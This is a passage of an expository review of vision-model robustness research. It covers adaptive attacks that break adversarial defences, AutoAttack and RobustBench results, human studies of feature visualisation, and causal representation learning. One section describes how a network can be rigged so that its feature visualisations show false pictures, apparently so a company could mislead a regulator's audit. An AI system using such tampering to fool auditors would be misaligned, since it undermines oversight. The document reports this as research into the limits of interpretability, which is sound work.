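Not every defence failed completely. One that used adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so this doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. The results do show that a defender's own adaptive test may be weak evidence that a defence works. Many defenders had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and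 colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### An automatic minimum test

Croce and Hein, both in Tübingen, partly automated the testing of defences with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are improved versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

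One of the PGD versions also replaces cross-entropy with a new loss. In its basic form this is

−(*z_c* − *z_other*) / (*z_first* − *z_third*),

where *z_c* is the score of the correct class, *z_other* the highest score among the other classes, and *z_first* and *z_third* the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so scaled-up scores no longer hide the gradient. The difference can be large. One CIFAR-10 network got 81.3% of unaltered images right. The cross-entropy version alone lowered this only to 79.7%, while the four attacks together lowered it to 40.2%.

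Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 that involve no randomness, 48 were less accurate under attack than their makers had reported, 13 by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The accuracy of one network for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. Adversarial training held up much better. A network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained this way in 2018 lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, and several defences that had been considered stronger turned out to be weaker than it.

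### The leaderboard in 2026

As of April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grew out of AutoAttack, ranked 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best classified 73.71% of attacked images and 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. An undefended network classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none of the attacked ones.

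The record has risen by about 30 points since Madry's network, but it may have stalled. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no entry later than 2024 in this ranking, though this could also mean fewer people are submitting models. Bunzel also found that, on unaltered images, the defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended ones with the same or a similar architecture, and 12 points less accurate than the best undefended network.

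The leaderboard gives two scores for each model, one from AutoAttack and one from the strongest reported attack. The choice of score matters a great deal for the three entries that add a component to a network already on the list.

| Added component | Network without it, best known score | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
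| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components seemed to help when tested with AutoAttack, but all three networks scored below the originals after attacks adapted to the components. This does not prove that the components did harm, since each score is only an upper limit on robustness, but it removes the evidence that they helped. Bunzel mistakenly relies on the first MeanSparse network's 75.28% to name it the most robust of all.

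AutoAttack also works better on some kinds of defence than on others. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues admit a network to *RobustBench* only if it generally has non-zero gradients, uses no randomness and runs no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. They invite adaptive attacks on all other defences. The k-winners-take-all network, for example, had 52.4% accuracy under attack in its makers' own tests. AutoAttack cut this to 18.5%, and more restarts of two of its component attacks cut it to 7.4%.

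A proof can guarantee a given network's robustness for a given ε. The leaderboard contains one network with such a proof, which covers 32.24% of the test images. Under the strongest attack, the network still classified 32.64% correctly, so a proof could cover at most 0.4 percentage points more. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

Even a proven score would apply only to changes within the limit. In a demonstration, Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. Three adversarially trained networks classified between 22% and 39% of the images correctly, while an undefended one classified 74% correctly. Adversarial training helps, however, when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

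Some critics think the test is too hard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of real attackers, but a weaker argument for relying on detectors, because Tramèr and colleagues easily got past one by designing the attack around it.

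### How to make a picture of what a unit detects

A BagNet gives a score for every patch of the image, but most networks are harder to interpret. Researchers often study them one unit at a time, where a unit is typically a single filter's output across the whole image. Feature visualisation, a popular method for this, works much like PGD. It starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how each pixel value affects the unit's activation and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The result is a synthetic image that activates the unit very strongly, which people examine to try to work out what the unit responds to.

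Without constraints, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns like those in adversarial examples. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image during the optimisation and add terms that favour more natural results. These changes make the pictures look better, but also make them depend partly on what people wanted them to look like.

### Do the pictures help people?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well reference images help people predict what activates a unit of GoogLeNet. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to say which was which. To help them decide, they were shown up to nine reference images that activated the same unit strongly and up to nine that activated it weakly. The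 references were either synthetic images made by feature visualization or photographs from ImageNet. The researchers made the task as easy as they could, to find out how helpful feature visualization is at its best.

With synthetic references, the ten participants in the main comparison chose correctly 82% of the time. Without references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the visualisations did help. But photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, raised accuracy to 92%, and people answered almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than lay people, and using units that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

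The comparison may favour photographs, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. But the network processes photographs in practice, so an explanation ought to help with them.

### Newer networks are no easier to understand

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and larger networks might have had units that were easier to interpret, since they can spread their computation over more units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

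With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the eight others was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. People did slightly worse on the most recent designs. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. The synthetic images helped noticeably more for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training than for an ordinary one, perhaps because optimising images for a robust network is less likely to produce adversarial patterns.

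These scores depend on the test's use of extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top. People did much worse when the references were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images, even though the references had not changed and the new photographs still activated the units more than nearly all others. Participants had apparently learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but rather little about how it responds to other images.

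The comparison between networks may favour GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed feature visualisation largely on that network. However, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, and the results with photographs do not depend on those settings. The study also assumes that single units are the right thing to look at. If a network spreads a feature over many units, each unit may look confusing even though the units together represent the feature in an orderly way.

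Testing people is also expensive. The researchers estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures, which might make it possible to train networks to be interpretable. In their own first attempts at such measures, neither how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image nor how rarely the unit became active predicted how well people would understand it.

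### Pictures that mislead

The experiments with people measured how much visualisations help when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found two ways to make the visualisations wrong on purpose.

The first adds a small circuit to the network. For example, one unit might respond to feathers and another to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualisation, which is easy because the synthetic images start as noise and never look natural. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. On photographs the new unit detects feathers, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. A slight change to the circuit can make the visualisation show any picture, including the *Mona Lisa*.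 When the researchers replaced every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second way, which needs no classifier, is to add units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the highest level the researchers had seen on natural images. Visualisations activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so the added units affect only the visualisations. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units ended up with nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

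Both tricks exploit the weakness that caused many defences to fail. A procedure that follows gradients from an artificial starting point can produce a result that has little to do with how the network treats photographs. That makes a defended network look safer than it is, or a visualised unit seem to detect something it ignores.

Altered networks are not typical, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such tampering may rarely be plausible, so they also examined ordinary networks. They compared which units become active for a visualisation of a cat and for photographs of cats. If the visualisation shows what the network uses to recognise cats, both should activate similar units. They found that networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a visualisation is reliable without already knowing a good deal about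 the network's structure. They still consider feature visualisations useful.

The result on ordinary networks is more troubling, but it does not invalidate the 82% that people achieved with GoogLeNet. A feature visualisation can give a useful hint about a unit even if the network processes the picture in an unusual way. It is best used to form guesses, which someone then checks against photographs, including ones that activate the unit only moderately. Visualisations are less suitable for audits, because the company being audited controls the network and could choose what the regulator sees. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a start-up that wants to hide something about its model from a regulator who relies on feature visualisations.

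## Would learning causes help a model when the data change?

A shortcut fails when the data change and the regularity behind it no longer holds. Bernhard Schölkopf and others have proposed building models around the relations between causes and their effects, which should survive such changes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) argues that a purely statistical model records which things occur together, which is enough only while conditions stay the same. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

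### Mechanisms that stay the same

The argument starts from a structural causal model, which contains one assignment for every variable:

*X_i* := *f_i*(*PA_i*, *U_i*).

*X_i* is one of *n* variables, such as the average temperature at a weather station. *PA_i* (for "parents") stands for its direct causes among the other variables, and *U_i* for random influences that the model does not explain. The function *f_i* computes *X_i* from *PA_i* and *U_i*. The sign := marks the direction from cause to effect. For example, moving a station uphill cools it, but cooling a station does not move it uphill. Arrows from causes to effects never form a loop, and the *U_i* are independent of each other. An intervention changes one or more of the assignments, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value.

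Under these conditions, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each:

*P*(*X_1*, …, *X_n*) = *P*(*X_1* | *PA_1*) × … × *P*(*X_n* | *PA_n*).

Each factor gives the probabilities of a variable's values once its direct causes are known. Schölkopf and colleagues call these factors causal mechanisms. The same distribution has many other factorizations, including some that condition causes on their effects, and they all fit the data equally well.

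According to the paper, the principle of independent causal mechanisms sets the causal version apart. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated.

The paper uses this principle to derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the distribution usually alters only a few mechanisms. If so, a model that represents the mechanisms separately can keep most of them in a new setting and relearn the rest from little data. A single counterexample could not refute the hypothesis, because it describes only a tendency and does not specify how small the change must be or how many mechanisms count as few.

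### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the physical process by which altitude affects temperature is much the same in both. The following figures are invented. Suppose that in two countries

temperature in °C = 15 − 6.5 × altitude in km + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C. Altitude has a standard deviation of 0.4 km in both countries, but a mean of 0.5 km in the first and 1.5 km in the second.

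| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Mean altitude | 0.5 km | 1.5 km |
| Mean temperature | 11.75 °C | 5.25 °C |
| Best rule for temperature | 15 − 6.5 × altitude | 15 − 6.5 × altitude |
| Best linear rule for altitude | 1.64 − 0.097 × temperature | 2.01 − 0.097 × temperature |

The rule that predicts temperature from altitude carries over unchanged, but the rule that predicts altitude from temperature does not. Its slope is the same in both countries (the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of temperature, or −1.04/10.76), but its intercept depends on the stations' average altitude. At 5.25 °C, the first country's rule gives about 1.13 km, whereas stations in the second country with that temperature have an average altitude of 1.5 km. A cold station may be high up, or it may be lower and unusually cold for its altitude. High stations are rare in the first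 country, so its rule treats part of the cold as noise.

Someone who knew the mechanism could correct the reverse rule with one new number, the second country's mean altitude. Small corrections like this are the practical benefit to expect if the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is right. But this correction works because only the distribution of altitudes changed. If the second country were also warmer at every altitude, the causal rule would fail too.

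### Finding the variables in images

A weather dataset already has columns for altitude and temperature. A photograph has only pixels, and no single pixel is a cause of anything of interest. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore write an image as

*X* = *G*(*S_1*, …, *S_n*),

where the *S_i* are causal variables, such as the positions of a finger and a cube, and *G* is the unknown process that turns them into an image. If the finger moves and the cube falls, two variables have changed but a great many pixels have. Causal representation learning tries to recover the *S_i* and the relations between them when it is given only *X*.

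Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions or supervision, even in the simple case where the hidden variables are independent. A simple example conveys the idea. Suppose images depend on two independent factors, size *z_1* and brightness *z_2*, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

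*a_1* = (*z_1* + *z_2*)/√2 and *a_2* = (*z_1* − *z_2*)/√2.

*a_1* and *a_2* are also independent and standard normal, and they determine *z_1* and *z_2*, which determine the image. A model built on *a_1* and *a_2* therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies. But changing only the size changes both *a_1* and *a_2*. No method that uses only the images can identify the real pair.

The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many such mixtures always exist, and in each one every new variable depends on every old one. The proof does not cover factors that influence each other, as causal variables usually do, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for them. The theorem also does not rule out that a method might succeed on data whose structure happens to suit it.

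To see whether this happens in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. The researchers could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. When they took settings that had worked on one dataset and measure of success and applied them to others, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time. Better separation also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although few of the models separated the factors well enough for a fair test.

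### Separating content from style

Later work therefore added information. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) used pairs of related images. They modelled each image as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), with content *c* and style *s*, and assumed that paired images share the same content but may differ in style. They proved that, under this model, a network recovers the content if it gives both images in each pair similar representations while spreading the representations of all images as widely as possible. Without the spreading, a network could match every pair by giving all images the same representation.

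The proof assumes that

- *f* is smooth and reversible, so that no information about *c* or *s* is lost in the image;
- nearly all combinations of content and style have some probability;
- every style variable has a chance of changing between the two images;
- the number of content variables is known;
- there is unlimited data, and training finds the best possible solution.

It does not require the hidden variables to be independent, and it allows content to influence style, but it recovers content only as a block. The learned numbers contain all the information about *c* and nothing else, but they may mix the individual content variables in any reversible way, so they do not yet give a causal model.

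In simulations, the learned representation explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. The researchers then rendered images of seven kinds of object. When they changed hidden variables directly, such as the colour of the lighting, a simple classifier could always identify the object's class from the representation. When they used ordinary image alterations instead, the classifier scored 0.42 out of 1 if the pairs differed by colour distortion, 0.14 (about the level of guessing) if they differed by small crops, and 1.00 if they differed by both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write that with only one alteration, the network seemed to encode shortcuts instead of the class.

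The choice of alterations thus determines what counts as content. If someone alters colour, the network discards it, even in medical images where colour may matter. The method avoids the impossibility result because a person has supplied knowledge about what should stay the same.

### A test with known causes

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a physical test. Their light tunnel has a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue brightness, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The three brightness settings and two filter angles are the true causes, and the methods had to recover them from the images and sensor readings. The task was feasible, since an ordinary network trained with the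 correct answers could predict all five from the images.

None of the three methods recovered the causes consistently:

- A method that Schölkopf had co-developed compares data from different interventions. Its average correlation with the true causes was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel it reached 0.89, so noise in the real images was probably the problem.
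- A method that compares different kinds of measurement recovered the three lamp colours but not the filter angles, even though two of the sensors measured those angles almost directly. It did about equally well on simulated data.
- CITRIS, which uses sequences over time and knows which cause was changed at each step, explained only 9% of the variation in the causes on real data and 12% on simulated data.

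Two of the three methods therefore failed even on the simple synthetic version. Gamella and colleagues consulted the developers of the first two methods and searched widely for good hyperparameters, but they could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. They also chose the causal relations between the five settings to match each method's assumptions, so the experiment tested whether the methods work with a real *G*, not whether real causes behave as the theory requires.

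Causal models have done better where people already knew the relevant variables. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a search for planets around other stars in which a causal model helped remove noise that the telescope had added to the brightness measurements of many stars at once. The search found 36 candidate planets, and astronomers later confirmed 21 of them.

### Causal features on real prediction tasks

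If the variables are already known, researchers can test more directly whether causes help when the data change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), working at the same Max Planck Institute as Schölkopf, did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether a person has diabetes. For each task, they trained models on one part of the data and tested them on a part that differed in some way. In the diabetes task, the parts contained people of different races.

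The researchers used published studies and expert advice to sort the features, the pieces of information a model may use. For diabetes, four of the 25 features clearly counted as causes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity, that may be both a cause and an effect. Six others, including high blood pressure, counted as effects of diabetes.

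Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within statistical error, on both familiar and new data. Models with the broader causal set came second, and those with the strict set came last. In seven tasks, the models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when the data changed. The strict causal models lost less in only one task, predicting hospital mortality, because they nearly always predicted the more common outcome. Adding effects to the causes improved accuracy on new data in all five tasks that had such features. Special-purpose causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models with the broader causal set.

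Some of these comparisons were lopsided. For hospital mortality, the strict set had five features and the full set had 7,491, so the strict models unsurprisingly predicted poorly. The broader set had 1,445 features, which partly answers this objection. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of features per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

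### How large must the shift be?

Defenders of the causal approach can reply that, in theory, a model based on the true causes is only guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error, and only if the other features may change in any way at all. Ordinary differences between states or hospitals are much milder than that. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, applicants can raise their credit score by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay a loan, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. A score based on causes would be harder to game. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not contradict the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs.

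Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, made this reply more precise with a small simulation, in which

*y* = *ax* + *s*(*b* · *r*) + noise.

Here *x* is the causal feature, *r* stands for the non-causal ones, and *s* is 1 in the training data. A model with all the features predicted better when *s* was also 1 in the test data, but a model with only *x* predicted better when *s* was −1, which reversed the non-causal relation.

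A simplified version shows where the balance tips. Suppose there is a single non-causal feature, *a* and *b* are 1, and *x*, *r* and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data, the average squared errors are:

| *s* in the test data | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (relation gone) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
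| −1 (relation reversed) | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The causal model is better only if the non-causal relation loses more than half its strength. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) gives a similar condition for benchmarks, which can test causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new data. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals is a real example, because a metal token from one hospital doesn't help the network at another.

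The other reply is that Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by judgement. Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps and found that many supposed causes, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relations with the outcome, while many features labelled non-causal were stable. They argue that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were distorting the relations.

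This explains why the causal models did badly, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use one. In most real datasets some causes are missing, and nobody can be sure which of the remaining features are causes. The explanation also risks becoming circular. If researchers conclude that a feature was not a proper cause whenever its relation with the outcome shifts, no result could count against the theory. Nastl and Hardt ask instead for real datasets on which causal methods outperform other methods, and suggest some candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals.

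### Learning which causal structure applies

Many methods also require researchers to specify how the features and the label are causally related. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tried to remove this requirement. They consider three basic structures, including one in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Each structure implies that something different should stay constant across settings. During training, their method measures how badly the network violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one the network can best satisfy.

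With 5,000 synthetic examples, the method identified the right structure in at least 95% of runs. On three image benchmarks, its average accuracy in unfamiliar styles or settings was 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points higher than that of standard training. But these gains came from networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and whose main part was then kept fixed. When the researchers trained the whole network in a test on photographs, the method scored 95.0% and standard training 95.1%. They had also set the strength of the causal penalty using accuracy on the test data, which a real user would not have. In another test, on digits with misleading colours, the method reached 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for standard training and the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

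The method still needs training data from several different settings, and it assumes that one of the three structures is at least roughly right. Behnam and Wang checked this on only one image benchmark, where none of the three fitted exactly.

### More varied data instead

The main alternative to learning causes is to train on so much varied data that few situations are new. This approach has a good record. Training on varied image styles made networks more robust to corrupted images, and CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web, came closest to matching people when researchers removed visual cues. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that bigger models and datasets can often do well on out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term, and they regard varied or artificially altered data as a rough way of preparing for the worst case. But they object that nobody can check in advance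 whether the data are varied enough, so the error on a shift the data don't cover may still be arbitrarily large. With the causal approach, the assumptions are at least explicit, though the prediction tasks show that they can be just as hard to check.

It is also hard to tell whether a model trained on web data generalises or has seen similar images before. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which left about 200 million. They then ranked these images by their similarity to a test set, such as ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet classes), and trained CLIP again without either the most similar or the least similar ones.

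Removing similar images from the training data reduced accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random ones, and which images were removed mattered more for CLIP than for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. So part of CLIP's accuracy on drawings comes from having seen similar pictures. This doesn't show that most of it does, because a model can also learn something general from such pictures. Even so, the same score can mean different things for the two models, because a set of drawings that is clearly out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs may not be for CLIP.
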